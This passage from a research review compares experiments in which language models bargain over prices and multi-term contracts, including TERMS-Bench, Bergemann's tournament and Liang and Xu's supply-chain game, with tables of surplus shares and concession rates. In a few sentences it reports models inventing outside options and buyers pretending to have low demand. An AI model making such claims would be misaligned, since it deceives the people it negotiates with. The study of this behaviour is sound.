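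Here Δ is the change in a term, and *d* and *s* are each +1 or −1: *d* gives the direction the model predicts the counterpart prefers, and *s* gives the model's own preferred direction.

Suppose a seller believes the buyer wants a low price and fast delivery. It cuts its price by a tenth of the permitted range and lengthens the delivery time by a fifth. The price cut counts as a concession of 0.10, and the slower delivery adds nothing. If the seller's own top priorities are a high price, slow delivery and a low trade-in allowance, its own gain is (−0.10 + 0.20 + 0) / 3, or about 0.03. With the price cut alone, its gain would have been about −0.03.

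In offers that contained a concession, own gain was usually close to zero or negative. With Qwen3, when only one side was informed, that side got the least in return for its concessions. DeepSeek-R1's sellers had negative own gain in every condition, but its buyers had a small positive own gain when only the seller was informed.

A model can bargain well and still have a negative own gain. A seller that starts by asking for its ideal contract can only lower its demands, and in a negotiation over price alone every concession has a negative own gain. The measure also leaves out anything the counterpart concedes in return in its next offer. It ignores how much each priority matters too, so the seller in the example could have a positive own gain and still be worse off if it cared five times as much about price as about delivery. Comparing informed and uninformed models is more useful than checking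 whether the own gain is positive or negative, because an informed model should be better at finding concessions it can offset with gains on other issues.

Across 123 negotiations over a sedan, Cosentino and colleagues found that the final price closely followed the first price anyone proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. If the models had been trading well, a buyer who cared little about price would have paid more in exchange for the options it wanted. The weak relationship between the final price and how much each side cared about it suggests that the models adjusted from an early number instead of looking for such trades. This doesn't prove that the first price caused the final one, because the models chose their own opening prices. Showing that would require assigning opening prices at random.

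### Forcing the models to plan a trade

Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides to plan an exchange before every offer. The model had to name something it could concede at little loss and something to demand in return, then combine them into a package. If the models' only problem was forgetting to ask for something in return, this should have helped.

The table shows how far the agreed contracts were from the nearest efficient one, meaning a contract that neither side could improve for itself without making the other worse off.

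| Model and information | Distance, no plan | Distance, with plan | No deal, no plan | No deal, with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, neither informed | 0.084 | 0.095 | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen3, both informed | 0.053 | 0.058 | 13% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1, neither informed | 0.109 | 0.120 | 8% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, both informed | 0.074 | 0.066 | 11% | 13% |

Knowing the other side's priorities brought the contracts closer to efficient ones. Planning had no clear effect on that distance, since each change was about the size of its sampling error or smaller. Cosentino and colleagues also report that planning made informed Qwen3 negotiators fail more often, but the evidence is weak. Failures rose from 13 to 20 in 100, and repeating the same condition can produce a difference of that size. With neither a plan nor information, Qwen3 failed 13 times in the first experiment and 5 times in this one.

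In one exchange, the buyer proposed a down payment of 15 per cent in return for a trade-in allowance of $7,000. The seller replied that it would include the accessories, but only if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade on its own, but the seller's undid the one the buyer had just made. The template asked the model for a new trade on every turn, but didn't ask it to respond to the other side's current offer or to work out what it would do if the other side refused. Because both sides used the template, the experiment also can't show whether a model that planned its trades would do better against one that didn't.

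### When information did pay

An older study, *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), reached a more favourable conclusion. In it, two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra negotiated a single price, with the seller opening. The study measured the result as the price minus the midpoint between the two limits, divided by the width of the zone of possible agreement. This equals the seller's surplus share minus a half, so it ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 for deals inside the zone.

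When both sides were in a hurry and knew each other's limits, and the range of prices acceptable to both was wide, the seller took an average of about 78 per cent of the surplus. When only the buyer knew the other side's limit, the two sides split the surplus about evenly. Deng and colleagues concluded that the models could exploit asymmetric information.

However, the buyer knew the seller's limit in both cases. The difference was that the seller no longer knew the buyer's limit, so the experiment measures how much that knowledge helped the seller. Measuring how much the buyer gained from its own knowledge would have required hurried pairs in which neither side knew the other's limit, but all the uninformed pairs were told to be patient.

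Knowing the buyer's limit probably helped the seller decide where to start. In the sample transcripts, a patient seller with a limit of 1,000 and no knowledge of the buyer's limit always opened at 2,000. If the hurried seller did the same with a buyer who would pay 2,900, the price could not go above 2,000, just above the midpoint of 1,950. A seller that knew the buyer's limit could open much higher.

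In the car sale, the matching comparison is between negotiations in which both sides were informed and those in which only the buyer was. Knowing the buyer's priorities changed the seller's score by −0.02 with Qwen3 and −0.01 with DeepSeek-R1. The two studies therefore still conflict when the comparison is the same.

Differences in general ability don't explain the results, because Gemini 1.0 Ultra is much older than Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. But GPT-4o-mini failed to use a known limit, which shows that the choice of model still matters.

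The prompts are a more plausible cause. Deng and colleagues told their agents to be strategic, aggressive and completely rational. Cosentino and colleagues told theirs to maximise their own outcome, but added that making a deal was important and that they should seriously consider reasonable offers. This may have encouraged the sellers to give way. But the buyers had the same general instructions, and Qwen3's buyers tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. Nobody has tested the more aggressive wording in the car sale.

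The remaining explanations are the number of terms and the kind of information, and the car sale differs from the price negotiations in both. GPT-5's results suggest that the kind of information matters a lot. When bargaining over a single price, it gained little from information about the counterpart's urgency and stance but a great deal from knowing its limit. A negotiator can base an offer directly on a limit. A seller with a list of the buyer's priorities can see that the buyer badly wants a luxury interior, but not how much more the buyer would pay for one, so the seller has to find out what each concession is worth by asking for something in return. The car sale instructions advised informed models to offer the other side just enough to accept, but did not specify how much that was.

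None of these experiments gave a model the other side's walk-away value in a negotiation over several terms. Adding that information to the car sale, along with the exact weights needed to use it, would show whether the sellers gave value away because they lacked a usable number or would have done so anyway.

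## Opening offers and the pace of concessions

A seller that has no idea what the buyer would pay still has to name a first price and decide how quickly to lower it. The first price is the most the seller can hope to get, since no sensible buyer would offer more. It also gives the buyer a first upper bound on the seller's limit.

### What a faster pace costs

One way to measure premature concession is the concession rate of Bergemann and colleagues, which is the fraction of the remaining distance to its own limit that a party gives up in one round. For a buyer or seller with limit *L* that moves from price *p*ₜ to *p*ₜ₊₁, the rate is (*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ) / (*L* − *p*ₜ).

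A rate of 0 means the party repeated its last offer, and a rate of 1 means it went straight to its limit. Whether a given rate is premature depends on how much time is left and what the other side is doing. Giving up half the remaining distance to the limit may be sensible in the last round, but it rarely is in the second, while the buyer is still raising its offers.

Suppose the seller of the machine has a limit of 6,000 and asks 11,000. The buyer, whose limit is 12,000, starts at 5,000 and gives up 10 per cent of its remaining distance each time. Each side accepts once the other's offer is at least as good as its own next offer would be.

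| Offer | Seller conceding 10% | Seller conceding 30% | Buyer conceding 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 11,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 10,500 | 9,500 | 5,700 |
| 3 | 10,050 | 8,450 | 6,330 |
| 4 | 9,645 | 7,715 | 6,897 |
| 5 | 9,281 | 7,201 (buyer accepts) | 7,407 |
| 6 | 8,952 | – | 7,867 |
| 7 | 8,657 | – | 8,280 |
| 8 | 8,391 (buyer accepts) | – | – |

The slower seller gets 40 per cent of the surplus, compared with 20 per cent for the faster one, but it needs 15 offers in total from the two sides rather than nine. If the talks ended after five offers each, the slower seller would have no deal. If each offer after the ninth reduced the value of a deal by 10 per cent, the slower seller's gain of 2,391 would shrink to about 1,270, compared with the faster seller's 1,201.

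A higher opening offer can make up for some of the disadvantage of conceding quickly. If the faster seller had started at 18,000 and still conceded 30 per cent each time, it would have accepted the buyer's sixth offer, 7,867, for 31 per cent of the surplus. The buyer in this example ignores the asking price when choosing its offers, so the whole improvement comes from the seller having further to come down.

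A slow pace also makes the limit harder to infer, but only because real offers are irregular. If the reductions were exact, the buyer could work out the limit from two of them at any pace, as with the bicycle seller. If the second drop is 50 larger or smaller than in the table, the buyer would estimate the faster seller's limit at between about 5,400 and 6,500. For the slower seller, a second drop of 400 instead of 450 would imply a limit of 8,500, and a drop of 500 would give no sign of a limit.

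### High openings in the model tournament

In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the seller always posted the first price. The averages below cover the items on which a deal was possible, and the concession rates include only negotiations that ended in a valid deal.

| Seller | Opening price ÷ own limit | Concession rate | Rounds | Deal rate | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.04 | 0.55 | 6.9 | 95.6% | 77.0% |
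| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.06 | 0.43 | 7.1 | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.07 | 0.52 | 6.1 | 95.2% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.14 | 0.54 | 6.0 | 94.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.97 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 92.1% | 49.6% |

o3 had both the largest surplus share and the highest deal rate, even though it opened at about three times its limit while the other models opened at about twice theirs. As a seller, it then conceded faster than any other model.

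Two pairs of sellers help separate the effect of the opening offer from that of the pace of concessions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 opened at almost the same multiple, but Pro conceded more slowly and took 15 percentage points more of the surplus. Flash and o3 conceded at almost the same rate, but o3 opened much higher and took 19 points more. The models differ in other ways too, so these gaps are only rough estimates of each choice's effect. The slower pace also had a drawback, since Pro closed the fewest deals of any seller.

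One possible reason o3 conceded fastest and still kept the most is that its opening price can be higher than any buyer could pay. For a Craigslist item posted at 1,000, the software sets the seller's limit between 300 and 450 and no buyer's limit above 1,050. With a limit of 375, o3's average multiple gives an opening price of 1,140, while the other models' multiples give about 740 to 800. Much of o3's first reduction therefore gives up money it could never have received. At their average concession rates, o3 would go from 1,140 to 719 and then 530, while Pro would go from 773 to 602 and then 504. The concession rate counts a drop from an impossible price the same as a drop from a price a buyer could pay, so it makes sellers with extreme openings look softer than they are.

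The prompts advised every model to open aggressively, and o3 may simply have taken that advice furthest. The tournament therefore shows how the models applied a recommended strategy, but not which of them would open high without being told to.

### Buyers that conceded quickly

For buyers, Bergemann and colleagues measure the opening as the percentage that the first counteroffer cuts from the seller's asking price.

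| Buyer | Cut from asking price | Concession rate | Rounds | Deal rate | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39% | 0.47 | 6.5 | 98.0% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 0.51 | 7.1 | 96.7% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% | 0.52 | 6.7 | 94.4% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 0.53 | 6.1 | 94.0% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 0.67 | 5.7 | 86.4% | 24.3% |

Here, the more slowly a model conceded, the larger its share of the surplus and the higher its deal rate, across all five models. Opening offers did not follow the same order. Flash opened with a larger cut from the asking price than GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3 did, but had the lowest surplus share and deal rate.

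At Flash's average rate, after two concessions a buyer has only 11 per cent of the distance from its opening offer to its limit left to concede. The seller can just wait for these concessions, which explains the small surplus share but not the missed deals, since a buyer that close to its limit should be easy to satisfy.

Tough sellers are also unlikely to have caused the missed deals. Flash closed 91.5 per cent of possible deals with o3, which took 88 per cent of the surplus, but only 83.3 per cent with DeepSeek-V3, the softest seller. Impatience could explain both the quick concessions and the missed deals, because Flash's talks were the shortest of any buyer's. The concession rates exclude failed talks, so they can't show how Flash behaved in those.

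Flash captured its smallest share of the surplus, 16.7 per cent, on the fifth of items where buyers had the lowest limits. On the fifth with the highest limits, it captured 29.5 per cent. o3 captured between 44 and 50 per cent in every fifth. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the stronger models scale their offers to the value of the item, while the weaker ones depend on a wide zone of possible agreement to make up for their mistakes.

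Naming the first price didn't guarantee an advantage. When DeepSeek-V3 played itself, the seller got only 51.5 per cent of the surplus. In o3's self-play the seller got 67.7 per cent, which Bergemann and colleagues attribute to o3's strategy. But the seller got even more in Flash's self-play, 70.2 per cent, despite opening much lower, so a large seller's share can also result from a buyer that concedes easily.

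### Firmness against a programmed counterpart

TERMS-Bench gives cleaner comparisons because Zhang and colleagues ran every model and their three trivial programs on the same episodes. In the last column, missed deals count as zero.

| Model or program | Deal rate | Surplus share within deals | Average surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
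| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 64.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.5% | 63.3% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 98.2% | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.6% | 60.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97.1% | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
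| Program conceding 30% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Program conceding 10% | 94.5% | 30.7% | 29.0% |
| Program conceding 1% | 92.2% | 29.6% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |

Most of the differences between models don't appear in their deal rates. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both closed over 99 per cent of the possible deals, but Doubao's average share of the surplus, which the benchmark calls surplus efficiency, was 0.522, while Claude's was 0.694. On a sale with a surplus of 6,000, the difference is about 1,000.

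Among the three programs, the one that conceded fastest earned the most, which seems to contradict the lesson from the tournament. The 1 per cent program gained little from conceding slowly because it reached nearly all of its deals by accepting the counterpart's price. The counterpart was the one to accept in about a fifth of the 30 per cent program's deals and about four fifths of Claude Opus 4.7's. Slow concessions raise a negotiator's earnings only if it also refuses mediocre offers long enough for the counterpart to accept its price.

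Zhang and colleagues distinguish five bargaining styles by the paths of the offers, who closed the deal and what the model earned: anchor-and-hold, balanced, anchor-and-concede, accepter and refuser. The anchor-and-hold models were GLM-5.1, the two Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which took at least 64 per cent of the surplus in their deals. The balanced group, which included DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, took slightly less. Each model kept the same style against every version of the counterpart.

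A model that bargains firmly on price can still make offers that break its own limit. GLM-5.1 took the largest share within deals, but it made such offers in 24 of its 600 no-deal cases. None of these led to a deal.

The advantage of holding firm shrank in the hardest episodes, which tended to have a narrow zone and an aggressive counterpart. GLM-5.1's average share fell from 79 per cent in the easiest fifth of episodes to 40 per cent in the hardest, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 78 to 45 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell less and was the highest in the hardest group, at 51 per cent.

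No single pace is best in this test, because the program's reaction depends on its stance. In the Candid and Taciturn versions, when a model has just moved by less than a tenth of the allowed price range, the odds that its next offer is accepted rise by about half with a conciliatory counterpart and fall by about 40 per cent with an aggressive one. A tenth of the range is around two fifths of a typical bargaining zone, so most careful concessions count as small.

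### Losing ground to friendly wording

All 13 models earned less when the counterpart's messages contained informative hints, although a model that could read the counterpart's stance from those messages should be able to pace its concessions better. Zhang and colleagues report losses in surplus efficiency from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, but their full results include a larger loss of 0.072 for GPT-5.5. The average loss is about 0.044, a quarter of the gap between Doubao and Claude Opus 4.6. For nine of the 13 models, the loss is too large to attribute to chance.

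The program's rules help to explain this. Friendly messages come mostly from conciliatory counterparts, which are the ones that respond well to small concessions, so a model that answers friendliness with a generous concession gives up surplus unnecessarily. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that friendly wording leads models to concede too much, but the lost surplus is only indirect evidence for it. A direct test would compare the size of concessions after friendly and neutral messages. People may reward generosity in ways the program doesn't, so the same habit could lose less surplus with a human counterpart.

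Most models earned the least against the Adversarial version, whose messages apply pressure. This result is weaker evidence about the effect of wording, because the Adversarial program also bargains harder and takes an aggressive stance 80 per cent of the time.

In the tests with Amazon price histories, the loss from informative wording shrank for all eleven models and disappeared for three. The models could see a reference price for each product in these tests, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this partly kept them from overreacting to the counterpart's tone.

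### Opening well or being pulled by the other side's number

A high opening offer can work without influencing the other side's judgement, as with the seller who started at 18,000. In psychological anchoring, by contrast, seeing a high number leads the buyer to offer more than it otherwise would. In the car sales of Cosentino and colleagues, final prices followed first prices, but the models had chosen those first prices themselves.

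*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing anchoring. In its benchmark, AgoraBench, language models bargain over goods such as cameras and drones. The seller's initial price for a camera was 550 dollars in one condition and 520 in another, and in a third condition the buyer proposed a price first. The buyers were three older Gemini models.

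| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.6 | $432.1 | $422.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.2 | $455.4 | $434.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.4 | $476.0 | $485.6 |

Lowering the opening offer by 30 dollars lowered the average deal price by 12.5, 14.8 and 5.4 dollars. Oh and colleagues interpret this as anchoring bias, which is also found in people. They also suggest that making the first offer may be an advantage, but this held for only two of the buyers. Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more when it made the first offer than when the seller did.

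The price differences could arise without any bias. If a buyer makes the same first offer in both conditions and the two sides settle halfway between their opening offers, a drop of 30 in the asking price lowers the deal price by 15, close to the drop seen with the two Pro models. A buyer can also have a good reason to offer more after a higher opening. Sellers with higher costs tend to ask for more, so the opening is evidence about the seller's limit that a buyer should take into account.

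The buyer's first counteroffer shows more clearly than the final price how the asking price affected the buyer. Suppose a buyer with a limit of 12,000 offers 7,000 whether the seller asks 14,000 or 18,000. The offer is 50 per cent below the first asking price and 61 per cent below the second, so the higher asking price hasn't raised it. A buyer that always cuts 40 per cent would offer 8,400 and then 10,800, which is already within 1,200 of its limit. Bergemann and colleagues record both the cut from the asking price and the distance from the buyer's limit, so they could compare each buyer's responses to o3 and to milder sellers. Their averages alone can't show whether o3's openings raised the buyers' offers or just left o3 more room to come down.

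TERMS-Bench also allows a similar comparison, because the program draws the harshness of its opening at random. The closing price would again be a poor measure, because each of the program's offers starts from its last one. A harsh opening therefore makes all later prices from the program worse for the model, even if it doesn't influence the model's own offers. To isolate the bias completely, an experimenter would have to tell the buyer that the opening price was random and check whether the buyer's counteroffer still followed that price.

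Some models went back on their own offers. Oh and colleagues describe a negotiation in which GPT-4o-mini, as the buyer, offered 480 dollars, then 475, then 450, before returning to 480 and making a deal. With a limit of 500, its concession rates would be −25 per cent, −100 per cent and 60 per cent. The seller had little reason to accept 450 after being offered 480, so the retreat gained the buyer nothing. GPT-4o-mini never reversed a concession in its 1,800 TERMS-Bench episodes, where the instructions forbid it, but it often left so early that it had few chances to.

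## Responding to strong and weak bargaining positions

A negotiator's opening offer and pace of concessions should depend on which side needs the deal more. In *LLM Rationalis?*, the most direct test of whether models adjust to this, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that their models ignored leverage. Their results only partly support that conclusion, and models in other experiments did respond to the strength of their bargaining position.

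### A house sale between two copies of a model

Shah and colleagues used a house sale that Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues had designed for human bargainers in *Language of Bargaining* (2023). The house is listed at $240,000, and both sides see the same description and recent sale prices nearby. The seller's private limit is $225,000 and the buyer's is $235,000, so the zone of possible agreement is $10,000 wide and its midpoint is $230,000. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides in 100 negotiations, some in free text and some in a format that allowed only numbers.

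| Negotiators | Median price, free text | Median price, numbers only | Buyer's rigidity, free text | Seller's rigidity, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.008 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

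The people typically split the surplus evenly. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically sold at the seller's limit, which gave the buyer all of it.

The rigidity scores come from a curve that Shah and colleagues fitted to each side's offers:

*y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*),

where *x* is the turn and *y* is the offer. The tanh function traces an S-shaped step that is nearly flat, then steep, then nearly flat again. The offer halfway up the step is *d*, the height of the step is 2|*b*|, *a* sets how abrupt it is, and *c* helps to set when it comes. A seller who comes down from $240,000 to $230,000 has a *d* of $235,000 and a |*b*| of $5,000.

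The curve bends most sharply at two points, 1.32/|*a*| turns apart. Between them, the offers move at no less than two thirds of their top speed. The Concession-Rigidity Index is the fraction of the talks outside this burst:

CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*|*T*),

where *T* is the number of turns. In a six-turn negotiation, the index is 0.78 if |*a*| is 1 and 0.12 if |*a*| is 0.25.

A high rigidity score means that a party made its concessions in a short burst, not that it conceded little. A buyer who offers $225,000 on every turn never concedes, but its offers contain no burst, so the index can come out close to zero. Something like this probably happened with GPT-4.1-mini. Its buyer's curve centres on $225,000, the price it typically paid, and its rigidity was the lowest in the table. Shah and colleagues read that score as a sign of over-compliance, though a buyer who stays at one price until the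 seller gives in is being stubborn. They also describe the index as the fraction of turns on which a party refuses to concede, and by that definition the same buyer would score close to 1.

The deal prices are better evidence than the fitted scores, because the talks lasted only five or six turns and a curve with four parameters can fit four offers almost regardless of how the party behaved.

### Six balances of power

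Shah and colleagues varied leverage by rewriting the prompts. A strong party has a good BATNA and little time pressure, a weak party has a poor BATNA and a lot of time pressure, and a neutral party has no advantage or disadvantage. They ran each scenario with and without details of the house and its neighbourhood. The table gives median prices in thousands of dollars, and only the last column shows results without those details.

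| Scenario | Favoured side | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini | GPT-4.1-nano, no details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | Seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 | 232.5 |
| Weak buyer | Seller | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | Buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 | 231.0 |
| Weak seller | Buyer | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 | 232.5 |
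| Both weak | Neither | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 231.0 |
| Both strong | Neither | 230.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |

Without the details, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini settled at $225,000 in every scenario. GPT-4o-mini did too, except when the buyer was strong, when it settled at $227,500.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the models settled near one edge or the other of the zone of possible agreement, whether their bargaining position was strong or weak. They also note that weak sellers still made very high demands, and that o4-mini conceded fastest as a buyer when it had the stronger position.

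GPT-4.1-nano is reported as the one partial exception. With the house details, its rigidity was 0.71 in a strong bargaining position and 0.54 in a weak one. This made little difference to the price, because the seller took the whole surplus in five of the six scenarios. Without the details, the pattern reversed, with rigidity of 0.24 in a strong position and 0.74 in a weak one.

GPT-4.1-mini's prices are a better exception. With the house details, its median price was $230,000 with a strong buyer, $232,500 with a neutral buyer and $233,800 with a weak buyer, in both scenarios for each. Stronger buyers paid less, as one would expect, and the difference between a strong and a weak buyer is 38 per cent of the zone. The seller's position made no difference. Six medians could fall into this order by chance, and the pattern disappeared without the house details, but "ignored leverage" doesn't describe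 these prices well.

The other two models fit the conclusion better. GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in 11 of its 12 cases. With the house details, o4-mini responded to the seller's position backwards, with a strong seller getting less ($226,300) than a weak one ($235,000).

GPT-4.1-mini's original negotiations ended at $225,000. With the house details, making the seller stronger and making the seller weaker both raised the price to $232,500. Some other change in the wording must have affected the price more than any change in power did.

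### What the prompts changed

The prompts for strong and weak parties keep the seller's limit at $225,000 and the buyer's at $235,000. The strong seller has a house "in very high demand" and no financial pressure. The weak seller wants to sell "come what may" in a recession, but still won't accept less than $225,000. The strong buyer is an investor who has found a couple of similar houses at "around the same price". The weak buyer has children, a cramped apartment and no other leads.

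In bargaining theory, a reservation value already reflects the outside option. If the stated limits are true reservation values, the new descriptions of each side's BATNA add nothing, and splitting the surplus gives $230,000 in every scenario, so a model would be right to ignore the descriptions. But the buyer's $235,000 may be only a budget. In that case a good alternative should lower what the buyer is willing to pay, though it isn't clear from the prompt by how much. The buyer has no reason to pay more than $225,000 if the similar houses cost about that much, but can't afford them if they cost about as much as this seller is asking.

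Time pressure is different, because a more patient party can get better terms even when the limits stay the same. The price should therefore rise when only the seller can wait and fall when only the buyer can. How much it should move is unclear, because the prompts don't specify what a party loses by waiting. The whole negotiation is one phone call, and even a desperate seller loses nothing by making one more offer during it. Shah and colleagues also changed BATNA and time pressure together, so when a model did respond, we can't tell which change it responded to.

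Another difficulty is that each prompt describes only one party's situation. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) concludes that a better BATNA does not bring more power when each side's fallback is private and the bargaining always reaches an efficient deal, contrary to the familiar advice in *Getting to Yes*. The intuition is that if a better fallback earned better terms, a party with a poor one would gain by pretending to have a good one.

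Some models claimed outside options they did not have. Shah and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the tactics in the original free-text negotiations, and its labels showed invented BATNAs 7 per cent of the time with o4-mini, 5 per cent with GPT-4.1-nano and 3 per cent with people. Models invented them more often when the prompt left out the house details.

### Why buyers aimed at the seller's limit

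With all four models, the buyers in the original test had an "anchor" of exactly $225,000, the seller's secret limit. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a failure to work out how much room there was to bargain. But the strong and weak buyers' instructions both begin with "Your target price is $225,000". If the neutral buyer's instructions contain the same target, as seems likely, the buyers were probably just aiming for the number in their prompt. A buyer with that target and a seller who may accept anything from $225,000 up could easily settle at that price without either one reasoning about the other.

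The word "anchor" is also misleading here, because it refers to *d*, the middle of the fitted curve, which can be far from the opening offer. Among human participants, the median anchor was $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers. If those were opening offers, the typical buyer would have started by offering more than the typical seller was asking.

Shah and colleagues also claim that negotiating ability doesn't improve with better models, but they tested only four small models from one company, and only in self-play, which can't show this. One of the four, GPT-4o-mini, earned less than a third of the surplus share that almost every newer model earned on the same episodes in TERMS-Bench.

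### Patience as a number

Liang and Xu gave their models a much clearer difference in power. In their supply-chain game, both sides know what fraction of its profit each party keeps after each round of delay. When the buyer keeps 40 per cent and the seller 90 per cent, Rubinstein's formula gives the buyer only about 16 per cent of the surplus if the buyer makes the first offer. In Liang and Xu's benchmark, which also allows for the buyer's private information about demand, the buyer gets about 13 per cent on average.

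| Who is more patient | Buyer's share, benchmark | Buyer's share, self-play | Buyer's share, flagships of different companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller (buyer keeps 40%, seller 90%) | 13% | 40% | 46% |
| Buyer (buyer keeps 90%, seller 40%) | 91% | 71% | 81% |

The models responded in the right direction but not far enough. In self-play, the buyer's share moved by 31 points, about two fifths of the benchmark's 78-point change. Human bargainers responded by a similar fraction to changes in their fallback payoffs in Anbarci and Feltovich's 2013 experiment. The response was larger when GPT-5.2 negotiated with GPT-5-mini, with the buyer's share rising from about 26 per cent for the impatient buyer to 67 per cent for the patient one.

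Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the models divided the surplus. They also considered the model's capability tier, the buyer's level of demand and who opened. They measured how much adding each factor improved a statistical prediction of the buyer's share, averaged over the possible orders of adding them.

All four together explained 15.4 per cent of the variation in 1,998 deals, with patience accounting for 13.8 points. These figures depend on the settings Liang and Xu chose. The gap they used, between 40 and 90 per cent, is extreme, and a gap between 85 and 90 per cent would have explained much less.

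The company that made the model made a large difference, although it isn't one of the four factors. The average buyer's share in self-play was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. If the two patience settings missing from the table gave buyers similar shares, the company averages vary about 1.3 times as much as the patience averages. On that rough estimate, the company explains about 18 per cent of the total variation, slightly more than patience.

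The models may also have treated patience as a cue about who should get more, without working through what it implies. High-demand buyers sometimes pretended to have low demand to get a better price. Liang and Xu found that they did this least when they were impatient, the opposite of what the equilibrium predicts.

Liang and Xu's results also suggest that patience doesn't always help. They varied the patience announced for one side, kept the other side's at 90 per cent, and calculated what a company that really keeps 90 per cent per round would earn. As sellers, all nine models did best on average with the true figure. As buyers, five of the nine did better with a lower one, and GPT-4o-mini earned 278 more per negotiation when the prompt put its patience at 70 per cent than with the true figure. A buyer that appears impatient may gain by settling sooner. The counterpart also sees the announced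 figure, so these results can't show whether the patient side pressed harder or the impatient side gave way.

### When the role matters more than the position

Self-play can't show which models bargain best, so pairings between the three companies' strongest models are more informative. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus in these pairings and in self-play, averaged over all patience settings.

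| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

Liang and Xu emphasise that Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller against every buyer. It was also the strongest buyer against every seller, though its lead over Gemini 3 Pro was modest when buying from the other two. Gemini still has the higher average as a buyer, at 67 per cent of the surplus, because its average includes deals in which it bought from Qwen3-Max, while Qwen3-Max's average leaves out the deals in which it bought from itself.

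The 91 per cent in the corner therefore reflects a strong buyer meeting a weak seller, both played by Qwen3-Max, rather than some advantage the model had found in the buyer's position. Liang and Xu's reading of the models' reasoning gives some idea of why. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to wait and then quote a price slightly above cost. Gemini 3 Pro discussed the two sides' patience directly and claimed 82 to 92 per cent of the surplus in its first offer.

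When two models from the same company bargained with each other, the better model did better in both roles. GPT-5.2 got 52 per cent of the surplus when buying from GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini got 35 per cent when buying from GPT-5.2. Patience had a much larger effect than this 17-point difference, moving the buyer's share by 41 points in the same pairings. Opening first hardly mattered. In self-play, buyers got 54 per cent when they opened and 53 per cent when they didn't.

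In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 models took a larger share of the surplus in their deals as sellers than as buyers, although the simulator treats the two roles alike. The difference ranged from 1 point for Grok 4.20 to 14 for Claude Opus 4.7. Only GPT-4o-mini did better as a buyer. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the models expect sellers to be demanding or whether the limits on allowed prices leave sellers more room to open aggressively.

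Qwen3.6 Plus, a later model from Alibaba, took 8 points more as a seller in this test, so an advantage in one role may not carry over to another game or a newer model. A company that tested a model in only one role could easily mistake such an advantage for general negotiating skill.

### Urgency that the model has to notice

In some TERMS-Bench episodes, the counterpart is unusually urgent. The model is not told this, but it could hold out for more if it detected the urgency. The table gives average surplus shares, counting missed deals as zero.

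| Model or program | Ordinary counterpart | More urgent counterpart | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.0% | 73.8% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 57.7% | 63.0% | 5.3 |
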